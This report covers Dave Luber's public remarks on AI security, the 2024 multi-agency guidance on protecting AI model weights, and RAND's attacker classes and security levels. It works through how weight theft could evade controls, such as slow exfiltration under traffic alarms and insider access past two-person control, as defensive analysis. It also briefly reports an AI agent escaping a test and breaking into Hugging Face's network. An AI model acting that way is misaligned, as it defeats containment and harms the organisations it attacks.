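# Dave Luber on protecting AI model weights from theft by foreign states

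## Dave Luber's public statements on AI theft

Dave Luber is a former US intelligence official who directed the Cybersecurity Directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA) from April 2024 to May 2025. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US government systems that handle military, intelligence or classified work. During Luber's tenure, the agency published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, which included advice on guarding model weights against theft. On separate occasions, Luber himself has talked about foreign threats to AI systems and about Chinese theft of intellectual property. He is not known to have mentioned model weights in any public statement.

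### What model weights are, and why a state might steal them

An AI model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. A long series of numbers inside the model determines that output, and NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, calls these numbers the model's weights. During training, a program runs the model over large amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. After training, the weights are stored in computer files, which anyone with access can usually copy.

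Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, takes a great deal of money, specialised chips and expert labour. A state that copied the weights would get the model without most of that expense. It could run the model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't monitor its use or cut off access, and could train it further to remove safeguards or suit military work. The developer might not notice the theft, because it would still have the original. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model, and the stolen model would lose value as better ones appeared. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's study of the problem, describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nations.

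### Luber's career

Luber joined the NSA from high school through a work-study programme and stayed for 38 years. He spent much of that time on offensive operations. He was chief of the Remote Operations Center, part of the agency's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, according to The Record's *NSA cyber director Luber to retire at month's end*. He also ran the agency's Colorado site and worked as a programme director in the Pentagon's intelligence office. He later became executive director of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. This made him its highest-ranking civilian and third-in-command. The organisation under him had more than 12,000 people, according to an official biography published by NIST, the US standards institute.

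Luber became deputy director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate in 2020, he said in an interview for Cyber Focus' *Signals Intelligence, Zero Trust, and the Next Generation Workforce* (2024). He succeeded Rob Joyce as director on 1 April 2024. According to NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024), the directorate protects national security systems, the Pentagon and the companies that supply the military, and aims to "prevent and eradicate" cyber threats against them. Luber thought his earlier work was useful there. He told Cyber Focus that "you need to use the hacker mentality" to work out how to protect critical systems.

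Luber's public statements as director date mostly from 2024, because his time in the post was short. The Record reported in May 2025, citing three unnamed sources, that he would retire on 30 May. The administration had recently fired the agency's chief, Timothy Haugh, and the agency was trying to cut 8 percent of its civilian staff, but Luber took ordinary retirement rather than the early-retirement offer. A few weeks earlier, he had dropped off the programme of the RSA Conference, a large annual security gathering in San Francisco, where he was due to give the "State of the Hack" address.

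### The AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI security unit before Luber became director. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. (The agency has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center.) The announcement followed an internal NSA study that, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), identified securing AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge.

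Nakasone's own account of the study instead emphasized a "clear need" to focus on AI security and the "particular responsibilities" the NSA has as the federal manager for national security systems, according to Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. Nakasone said that foreign adversaries were developing their own AI quickly and that the agency expected them to "begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities" in American and allied systems. Breaking Defense, covering the same speech, reported this forecast as something adversaries were already moving quickly to do.

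*AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reports that Nakasone said adversaries had for decades used "theft and exploitation of our intellectual property" to advance their interests, and would now try to co-opt American advances in AI and corrupt the country's use of them. He defined AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and added the requirement that "malicious foreign actors can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities". The definition needed this addition to cover theft, because a stolen model has not learned, done or revealed anything wrong. "Capabilities" could include weights, but also source code, training methods and chip designs, and Nakasone did not say which he meant.

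Nakasone placed the new unit inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the unclassified office where agency analysts trade information with companies. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The location also suited another of the unit's jobs, helping industry understand the threats to its intellectual property. Luber was deputy director of the parent directorate at the time, but the statements about stealing American AI are Nakasone's.

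### Luber's statements in office

Luber made his first public remark on AI as director two weeks into the job. On 15 April 2024 the center issued its first guidance, "Deploying AI Systems Securely", with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the press release from the NSA (2024), he said, "AI brings unprecedented opportunity, but also can present opportunities for malicious activity." He added that the NSA was well placed to offer guidance, expertise and threat analysis. His comment does not mention theft and could apply to almost any AI risk. The agency aimed the guidance at owners of national security systems and defence companies that run AI systems built by others, but said that anyone bringing AI into a managed environment could use it.

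He appeared at the RSA Conference with Joyce, his predecessor, in a session that NSA (2024) listed for the morning of 8 May. RSA Conference's *State of the Hack 2024* describes the session's subject as the current state of exploitation across the internet by states and criminals. Luber was most worried about the moment when "cyber can turn to physical", according to HealthITSecurity's *NSA leadership discusses critical infrastructure cyber threats*, and gave the example of water overflowing after an attack. He stressed the repeated targeting of critical infrastructure and the threat from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. He also called ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) a continuing national security concern, citing that year's attack on the payments firm Change Healthcare.

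Luber talked to reporters at the same conference about Chinese methods. He said China had shown "a new form of tradecraft", in remarks that The Record later reprinted, and that being caught would not make its hackers stop. He expected them to look for ways around the detection guides that the NSA and its partners had published. The Record sets those remarks against a wider change in how Washington saw Chinese hacking, which it had previously associated with stolen intellectual property. After Volt Typhoon and a second campaign, Salt Typhoon, which targeted telecommunications companies, officials worried more about traditional spying and about hackers positioning themselves inside networks ahead of a possible war. Luber's year in office fell in the middle of that change, which probably partly explains why he said so little about theft.

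His fullest statement about AI came on the NSA's own podcast. JBSA News' *Cybersecurity is National Security* (2024), a notice from a Texas military base, dates the episode to early September 2024. The conversation itself was probably older: Luber said that the agency had set up the AI Security Center "six months ago", which points to the spring. His colleague on the programme, Major General Jerry Carter, had been describing AI as a source of advantage on the battlefield and asked for his thoughts. Luber answered with the center's three objectives, which the transcript of NSA's *Cybersecurity is National Security* records as follows:

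- to "detect and counter foreign threats that would impact AI systems" that the government would want to use in national security systems
- to build deep partnerships with industry and with those in the national security community who want to use AI for warfighting or intelligence
- to develop and promote best practices in securing AI, for which he pointed listeners to the April guidance.

The first objective is the closest Luber came in office to discussing foreign states and AI models. It differs slightly from the NSA's April press release, which described the center's first purpose as detecting and countering "AI vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in the systems themselves. Luber talked about foreign threats, meaning the people who might exploit those flaws, but he tied the threats to systems that the US government would want to use. The most natural reading of a threat that would "impact"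 such a system is tampering, which would matter to a general who relies on AI to sort intelligence. The words could also cover theft, since an adversary can study a copied model for weaknesses, but Luber did not say that they did.

### Noisy theft and quiet access

Theft came up a month later, in an interview that did not discuss AI security. In the 2 October 2024 episode of Cyber Focus, Frank Cilluffo, who hosts the show for the McCrary Institute at Auburn University, asked Luber how he saw the threat environment. Luber focused on China and Russia, and compared Volt Typhoon with ordinary Chinese espionage to explain what was new about it.

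Luber told Cyber Focus that when hackers steal intellectual property, they have to move it out of the network, so there will be "a lot of data going over the line" and defenders have a chance to see a spike in activity. Volt Typhoon gives them much less to see. It brings in little or no malicious software of its own and uses the ordinary commands of the victim's operating system, a practice security specialists call living off the land, so its actions look like routine administration. Luber suggested that such an intruder might return only every 90 days to check that it can still get in, and wait for a "time of their choosing" to act. Defenders are unlikely to spot that unless someone tells them what to look for. The NSA and its partners published a guide to hunting for such intruders in May 2023, with contributions from about a dozen companies, and added to it in February 2024.

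He was talking about intellectual property in general, and the figure of 90 days was an illustration that he introduced with a "maybe". The contrast only partly holds for model weights. The weights of a frontier model fill very large files, so copying them all at once should produce the kind of surge he described. But an intruder could combine the two methods by keeping quiet access for months and copying the files only on the last night, or could spread the copying over weeks so that no single day stood out. A surge would also be harder to notice at a company that routinely moves model files between data centres, because heavy traffic is normal there.

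Luber said that attackers change their methods to suit their aims. He gave the example of Russia, which he said opened its war in Ukraine with destructive cyberattacks, including one on satellite modems, and later decided that espionage on Ukrainian networks was more useful on the battlefield. By the same logic, defenders who have learned to look for one pattern of Chinese activity should not count on seeing it again.

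Luber advised organisations to stop relying on the edge of the network to keep intruders out. Attackers keep finding holes in the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that sit there. On the NSA podcast, Luber counted nine major vulnerabilities in perimeter systems since January. By the October interview the number was over a dozen, in products from many manufacturers. He said on the podcast that anyone who defends only the perimeter does not have "a good plan". He wanted manufacturers to build more secure devices, an approach known as secure by design, but thought this would not be enough.

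Luber also recommended zero trust, a way of designing networks that assumes a breach and limits what an intruder can reach. In a traditional office network, someone who gets past the firewall can often move from machine to machine, because the machines accept connections from anywhere inside the network. Zero trust requires every request to be verified, wherever it comes from. Luber listed several of its parts for Cyber Focus. Identity and access management verifies users and controls what they may use. Tags mark sensitive data so that the same rules apply wherever it moves. Micro-segmentation divides the network into small zones with controlled connections between them, and separates industrial equipment from business systems. Monitoring covers the whole network. An attacker who takes over one employee's laptop must then break through again, with another chance of being discovered, to reach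 what Luber called "the critical data that you're trying to protect".

An AI developer's critical data would include the weights, so the same reasoning largely applies. It applies less well when the thief has an insider's access. An engineer whose work requires access to the weights has already passed the checks, and so has a spy using that engineer's account. Segmentation does little to stop either. Luber did not discuss that case in the two interviews.

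### Since his retirement

Luber left government in 2025, and the RSA Conference now lists him as the founder of Luber Cyber. He returned to the conference in March 2026 to look back on the predictions he had made there in 2024.

On 5 August 2026, Luber and Joyce shared a panel at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Some weeks earlier, an AI agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into the network of the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the striking quotes in Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) are from Joyce, including the headline's comparison to the Morris Worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Joyce also argued that companies should install security updates on internet-facing devices without testing the updates first, because AI now lets attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws so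 quickly.

Luber said that five years earlier, mainly well-resourced states had used zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the developer, while ransomware gangs had relied on known flaws that their victims had neglected to patch. "I think that's changed," he told the audience. As advanced AI spreads, he said, ransomware groups could acquire more undisclosed flaws and use them more freely. *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) gives the same account, drawing on Nextgov's report.

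Here Luber describes AI as a tool for attackers, whereas the center's three objectives were about protecting it. The remark still matters to anyone guarding a model, because a defence that assumes only a few states can break in through an unknown flaw would need to be reconsidered if criminals could do it too. A criminal group that had stolen a set of weights could demand a ransom from the developer or sell them to a government. Luber did not make this connection to model weights himself, and spoke only of ransomware groups and their victims' networks.

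### The missing mention of weights

Luber does not use the word "weights" in the full transcripts of the NSA podcast and the Cyber Focus interview. The word is also absent from his comment on the April guidance and from press reports of his remarks at the 2024 RSA Conference and at Black Hat. He talked about foreign threats to AI systems in one interview and Chinese theft of intellectual property in the other, but he never connected the two to warn that foreign intelligence services want to steal AI models. He led the directorate that published the advice on weights, but the wording of that advice is attributable to the agency and its partners rather than to him personally.

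Luber's silence is weak evidence about what he believed. Much of what an NSA official knows about foreign intelligence targets is secret, and both interviewers were asking about the agency's mission as a whole. His job may also explain some of the silence. He was responsible for the security of military and intelligence systems and their suppliers, and in that role an AI model is mostly a product the government buys and must be able to trust. The companies that train frontier models and keep the weights dealt with his directorate largely as voluntary partners.

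## The 2024 guidance on guarding model weights

"Deploying AI Systems Securely" came out two weeks into Luber's directorship, so most of the work on it probably took place under his predecessor, Joyce. The NSA's AI Security Center wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and four allied agencies. Luber's comment in the press release may not be in his own words, since an agency spokesperson, Iyube L'Bert, makes the identical remark about AI's "unprecedented opportunity" in IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems*.

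### Who the guidance is for

The agencies wrote for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, on their own premises or in a private cloud (computers that a provider reserves for one customer). CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) gives the same scope. A typical reader would be a defence contractor that licenses a model and installs it on its own servers. A company whose staff send questions to a model on OpenAI's or Google's servers is out of scope because it never holds the weights.

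NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is not intended for laboratories that train models either. For design and development, it refers readers to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA had published with the NSA and agencies from 16 more countries. The NSA announced those guidelines on 27 November 2023 (NSA, 2023). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND contributed to them.

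The 2023 guidelines distinguish between an attacker who acquires the weights directly and one who reconstructs what a model does by sending it queries. NCSC and its partners recommend protecting against direct theft with standard security practice, access controls in research as well as deployment, and separate environments for sensitive code and data. They also advise developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the weight files as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, so it can expose tampering but not theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

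The 2023 guidelines contain little else about weights and are mainly for companies that build products on hosted models. A laboratory with an unreleased frontier model would therefore find less specific advice on guarding weights in these developer guidelines than a contractor would find in the 2024 guidance.

### Why guard weights, and from whom

The agencies call weights "the essence of the AI system". They reason that producing weights takes many costly inputs, including computing power, training data that may be sensitive, and improvements to the training algorithms. Sella Nevo of RAND gives nearly the same explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, and cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million.

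That mostly describes the developer's loss. A contractor whose licensed copy leaked could keep using it, but the leak could still harm the contractor. If the contractor had trained the model further on its own documents, a thief might recover some of their contents from the weights. A thief could also test the stolen copy in private for inputs that make the contractor's system fail. But if the contractor runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the weights hold no secrets until the contractor changes them.

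In the 2024 guidance, NSA and its partners name no country and refer only to "malicious cyber actors". These actors have a history of stealing secrets and intellectual property for their own advantage, and may now try to "co-opt" deployed AI systems for malicious ends. Nakasone had said much the same at the National Press Club six months earlier, but about foreign adversaries. The seven agencies may have found "actors" easier to agree on, or they may have wanted to include criminals. They present theft as something these actors did in the past and the hijacking of AI systems as the new danger. They discuss the theft of weights only later.

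### Controls on people

The guidance lists only three items under the heading "Protect model weights" and spreads the rest of the advice through the document. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend limiting access to a set of privileged users under two-person control, a rule that no one can perform a sensitive action alone. If one engineer asked to export the weights, the system might refuse until a second engineer approved. A spy who had recruited one of them, or stolen one password, would then be unable to take the file.

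Two-person control fails if the engineers collude or if the second one approves requests without reading them. It also does little to stop an intruder who takes over the program that runs the model. That program has to open the weight file whenever it restarts, which may happen at night with nobody at work, so it can read the weights without either engineer's approval.

The agencies recommend phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. This requires a second proof of identity that a fake website can't capture and reuse, such as a physical key that responds only to the genuine site. They also recommend that administrators use privileged access workstations, which are separate computers used only for administrative work. That way, opening a malicious email attachment on an ordinary laptop doesn't expose the machine that controls the weights. Neither measure prevents theft by an engineer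 who is authorized to log in.

The agencies' main answer to insiders is logging, combined with software that flags departures from each account's normal activity. The software would flag an engineer who has never exported a model and suddenly reads the entire weight file, but not one who copies weights every week as part of the job. The alert may also come too late, so the agencies recommend having a way to block suspected users immediately and, in a major incident, to cut all inbound connections to the model. Cutting inbound connections might not end a theft, because malicious software already inside the network can open an outbound connection.

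### Controls on the file and the hardware

The agencies advise encrypting weights while they are stored on disk ("at rest") and keeping the encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. An HSM is too slow to decrypt a very large file, so it normally guards a master key that unlocks a second key, which a server uses to decrypt the file. This prevents someone who steals the disk from reading the weights, but someone who controls the server can use the HSM to unlock the file just as the server does.

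The agencies similarly advise organisations to store archived copies separately from their decryption keys. RAND recommends regularly backing up weights in secure locations. Backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

The agencies also advise organisations to "aggressively isolate" where they store weights. They suggest a protected vault, a separate enclave of the network, or a hardware security module (HSM), although an HSM is designed for keys and would rarely have room for a large model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* similarly advises keeping weights on secure servers, not on local devices. Isolation gives an intruder on the office network another boundary to cross. But the enclave must have at least one connection to the servers that run the model, and an attacker would look for it.

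The agencies also recommend two controls against leaks from the equipment itself. The first is switching off unneeded hardware communication, such as a wireless card or a spare network port. This leaves fewer routes for taking data out, though the network link that carries the model's answers has to stay on. The second is protection against side channels, which are physical clues such as power use, timing or radio emissions that reveal what a chip is doing. Extracting a whole model this way would be very slow. An encryption key is a much easier target because a common type is only 32 bytes long, but the thief would still need a copy of the encrypted file.

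The agencies also want organisations to harden the interfaces that give access to weights, to make the weights harder to steal. They say, for example, that an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send queries to a model, should return only the data that the task needs. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and an outsider can learn more about the model from the full list of probabilities than from the chosen word.

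The example doesn't fit its purpose very well. The agencies say that minimal answers inhibit "model inversion", but that term usually means recovering training data, not weights. Minimal answers also don't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary output. Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that the NSA, FBI and CISA warned about distillation in September 2026.

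Finally, the agencies call for organisations to delete models and keys automatically and irretrievably at the end of any process that exposes them. This removes working copies that might otherwise be forgotten, provided the organisation knows where they are. It conflicts somewhat with another recommendation, to keep backups that nobody can change, but an organisation can satisfy both by encrypting the backup and later destroying the key.

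### An illustrative case

Suppose a defence contractor licenses a model with 70 billion weights and stores each one in two bytes. The file is 140 gigabytes (GB).

The developer sends the file over an encrypted connection, with a hash and a digital signature. The contractor checks both to confirm where the file came from and that nobody has altered it. Model files can contain malicious code, so the agencies advise against running a new model straight away. The contractor first inspects it in a secure development zone. The scanner can't examine encrypted weights, so the contractor has to decrypt them for the first time here, possibly on a machine with weaker protection than the one that will eventually run the model. The contractor should securely delete that working copy afterwards.

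The contractor then encrypts the file with its own key, places it in the enclave and leaves the master key in the HSM. Most of the controls apply at this stage. To export the file, an engineer needs a physical login key, a privileged workstation and a colleague's approval, and the system logs the request.

To run the model, a server uses the HSM to unlock the file, decrypts it and loads the weights into the memory of its AI processors. If 140 GB is too much for one processor, the server divides the weights among several. The weights stay in memory unencrypted for as long as the model runs, which could be weeks. Encryption at rest doesn't protect them during that time, and an intruder with full control of the server may be able to copy them. The contractor has to rely on other defences, such as running the model inside a sealed-off virtual machine, restricting administrators' access and monitoring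 the network.

Some newer processors can shield a program's memory from the rest of the machine, but the agencies do not mention this. In June 2024, SecurityWeek reported on RAND's study and listed hardware that keeps weights secure during processing among measures that could take five years to put in place. More recently, the company OPAQUE proposed an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

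An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out. The time this takes depends on the speed of the transfer:

| Transfer speed | Time to copy 140 GB | Most data sent in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | about 19 minutes | 140 GB |
| 10 megabits per second | about 31 hours | 108 GB |
| 144 kilobits per second | 90 days | 1.6 GB |

Suppose the contractor sets an alarm for any machine that sends more than 10 GB a day to an outside address. At the highest speed, the alarm sounds after 80 seconds, but the thief needs only about 17 more minutes. A human analyst may not react in time, so the system would have to cut the connection automatically. At 10 megabits per second, the alarm sounds after a little over two hours, leaving more than a day to respond. The 90-day transfer uses less capacity than a typical video call and never sets off the alarm.

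Luber's remark that stolen data tends to show up as a spike in traffic therefore holds only when the thief sends the data quickly. Lowering the threshold to 1 GB a day would catch the slow transfer, but it would also flag many ordinary uploads. The contractor could instead add up traffic over several months, since 140 GB sent to one unfamiliar address would stand out, but the thief could use many addresses. The thief could also shrink the file to 35 GB by storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality. The 90-day transfer would then need only 36 kilobits per second.

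The agencies also recommend a firewall with an allow list, which restricts transfers of any size. If it lets the model's server contact only a few named machines, an intruder can't send files from the server directly to any other machine and has to find a way through one of the permitted ones. Slow copying is also risky for the intruder, who must go undetected for three months. If the contractor installs a new version of the model halfway through, the two halves of the stolen file won't match.

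### Advice without a standard

The 2024 guidance is voluntary. The agencies provide it "as is", without warranty, and heavily qualify parts of it. For instance, they advise using hardware protections for stored weights "as feasible". They set no limit on how many people may have access, no deadline for responding to an alarm, and no test of whether storage is isolated enough, so two contractors could both claim to follow the guidance and have very different protection.

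The agencies link many of the controls to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation. The goals are often much weaker than the controls. For example, the goal linked to two-person control is to separate ordinary accounts from administrators' accounts, which a company could do while still letting a single administrator copy the weights.

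Unlike RAND's security levels, the guidance does not rank controls by the attacker they would stop. Phishing-resistant login is useful against ordinary criminals, while shielding equipment against radio emissions matters mainly against a capable intelligence service. The guidance therefore gives little help to a contractor that can't afford every control and has to decide which to buy first.

The agencies say organisations must adapt the measures to their own "use cases and threat profiles", because methods of attack vary with the adversary. They also tell organisations to require a threat model from the developer, an account of how someone might attack the system. This is reasonable for a document with such a wide readership, and a fixed ranking might have dated quickly. But adapting the advice depends on knowing who is likely to attack, and a medium-sized contractor often can't tell whether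 a foreign intelligence service is targeting its model. The NSA is much better placed to know, but it named no states in the document. It offers defence companies separate cybersecurity services, which could fill some of that gap.

IT Brew reported that security professionals would have found little unusual in the guidance. Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, told it that AI mostly "amplifies and accelerates" existing problems. Her point fits much of the document, such as the advice on passwords and software updates, but two-person control over a model file is more than most businesses would attempt.

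Congress has since ordered stricter rules for military suppliers. Section 1513 of the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to create a security framework for AI that the department acquires and to make contractors follow it. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), expressly covers model weights and requires security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework but required a progress report by 16 June 2026.

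The law requires the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its programme for checking contractors' security. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that programme. Officials feared the requirements would drive companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Wakeman reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) that contractors still have to assess themselves but will not need the outside certification the Pentagon had planned.

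NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including model weights, and plans one part for developers. The project was still in development in October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, whose title follows a September executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. Illinois has gone further with a new law that, from 1 January 2027, requires the large frontier developers it covers to safeguard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

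## RAND's security levels for model weights

The NSA and its partners told organisations to fit their defences to the likely attacker, but did not explain which defences would stop which attackers. A few weeks later, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and his co-authors sorted attackers into five classes and listed the measures a company would need against each. They wrote mainly for frontier developers, but the measures also apply to a customer that runs a licensed model on its own premises.

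### How RAND built the scale

The team interviewed 32 experts, though the report's conclusion says 31. Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so earlier. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND also thanks Anne Neuberger, the first head of the NSA directorate that Luber later ran, but notes that not everyone it consulted supports all the conclusions. Because so many interviewees came from the companies, the report probably describes realistically how laboratories work, but its recommendations for them may also be less demanding.

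The team then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually by exploiting a software flaw
- stealing or guessing logins
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around that system, for example by finding a less protected copy
- attacking the AI software or the model, which includes distillation
- eavesdropping, side channels and reaching networks that have no outside connection
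- getting physical access, by anything from a planted device to a military takeover
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, blackmailing or planting employees.

Most attack methods on RAND's list had to have a known real-world case. RAND also included methods that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. Some methods are cheap, such as a USB cable that cost $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong defenses against one category of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one route to the weights.

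Experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible it would be for each class of attacker to use each method against an ordinary technology company. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. If a method scored 1 for criminals and 3 for states, for example, the defence against it would first appear at the fourth level. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

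The scores are rough averages, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. RAND suspects the scores understate the threat, because many of the officials it interviewed said most major state operations never become public.

### Five classes of attacker

The classes run from OC1 to OC5, short for "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the definitions:

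| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Maximum budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
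| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The insider in OC3 has far less money and expertise than the syndicate but starts with access to the company's systems. The budget rises tenfold between OC3 and OC4, but the bigger change is that a state can intercept communications and give its hackers legal cover.

The same country can run operations in more than one class. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a company that can withstand China's routine hacking might still lose its weights if Beijing made them a priority. Repeated attempts also raise the risk of theft. If a defence stopped 95 percent of operations and each attempt were independent, an adversary that tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

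AI is also increasing what a given number of people can do. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told a House subcommittee that AI agents can now find new software flaws on their own (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that second- and third-tier national hacking programmes lack skilled operators, so they might gain more from AI than the best programmes. Luber's remark at Black Hat about ransomware groups and zero-days is consistent with this. A gang with an OC3 budget may now be able to do some of what required a state's staff in 2024, although AI wouldn't give it a state's legal cover or wiretaps.

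### What each level adds

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as software updates and multifactor login. At SL2 a company stores weights only on servers, manages its encryption keys centrally, and logs sensitive access. Some laboratories may have fallen short of SL2 as recently as May 2025, when a leader of a project to develop SL5 said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

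SL3 is meant to stop them. The company must assume that an attacker already has some access. It cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and requires the rest to use a narrow software interface. A researcher might be able to submit a job that trains the model further and get the results back, but would have no command for copying the weights. The company also hires elite outside testers to attack its systems, sets decoys for intruders, and builds two independent layers of security so that a single flaw is not enough to let an attacker in.

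SL4 is the first level aimed at states. A state may hold many zero-days, so RAND advises companies to rely on hardware instead of software for protection at critical points. One such measure is a physical limit on how much data can leave the place where the weights are kept, which an intruder couldn't raise even by controlling every server there.

Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, which protects the weights while a model is running, when encryption at rest no longer does. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the server's administrators can't read, and it receives the key only after proving that it runs approved software. According to a paper on the technique from Anthropic, the weights still have to be decrypted somewhere because ways of computing on encrypted weights are not yet practical for large models. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed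 that confidential computing was the strategic next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

At SL4, the company also vets investors, tests employees' integrity, and has security staff who can find zero-days themselves and refuse to give way to other departments. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

At SL5 the number of layers doubles again, to eight. Except for the copies that serve users, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody enters the site unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and gives the weights protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence. If a critical system breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix it, even if customers lose service. RAND says the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers,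 but only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not believe that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A commercial model has to be connected because customers use it over the internet.

RAND suggested developing a counterpart to the hardware security module that could hold a whole model and answer queries without releasing the weights. The team left out any measure that needed new research, but some of the remaining work could still take years. Companies would probably need help from the national security community.

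The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought that SL3 would stop everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about the limit on outgoing data. Supporters thought it very useful and nearly free of side effects, while critics thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both could be right in different settings, because a limit that makes copying take three months from one server allows it in about two hours if an intruder controls a thousand of them.

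No one has publicly tested the upper levels against a real state operation, so SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed estimates. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### The levels and the 2024 guidance compared

The table below places the main controls from the 2024 guidance on RAND's scale. The placements are this report's own, not RAND's or the NSA's.

| Control in the guidance | Level where RAND first has a close equivalent | What RAND asks for beyond it |
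|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | SL2 | Tighter rules on who may use each interface, at SL3 |
| Encrypted weights, with keys in an HSM | SL2 | Encryption during use, at SL4 |
| Outside audits and penetration tests | SL2 | Continuous testing, at SL3 |
| Two-person control | SL3 | Far fewer people with access |
| Hardened interfaces to the weights | SL3 | Specialised hardware, at SL4 |
| Software that flags unusual behaviour | SL3 | Logs protected by hardware, at SL4 |
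| Isolated storage | SL4 | Complete disconnection, at SL5 |
| Shielding against emissions | SL4 | Added noise and time delays, at SL5 |

The agencies therefore recommend some measures that RAND reserves for defence against states. A contractor that adopted all of them would still not reach SL4, because it would lack confidential computing and the physical limit on outgoing data. Each of RAND's levels also includes everything below it, and the contractor might not even meet SL3, which requires a full insider-threat programme and two independent layers of security. The agencies also address tampering by recommending digital signatures and scans for malicious code, whereas RAND's report covers only theft.

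RAND's scale also suggests an order for buying protections, which the guidance did not give. RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, so a contractor with little money would start with login keys and encryption and leave shielding until much later.

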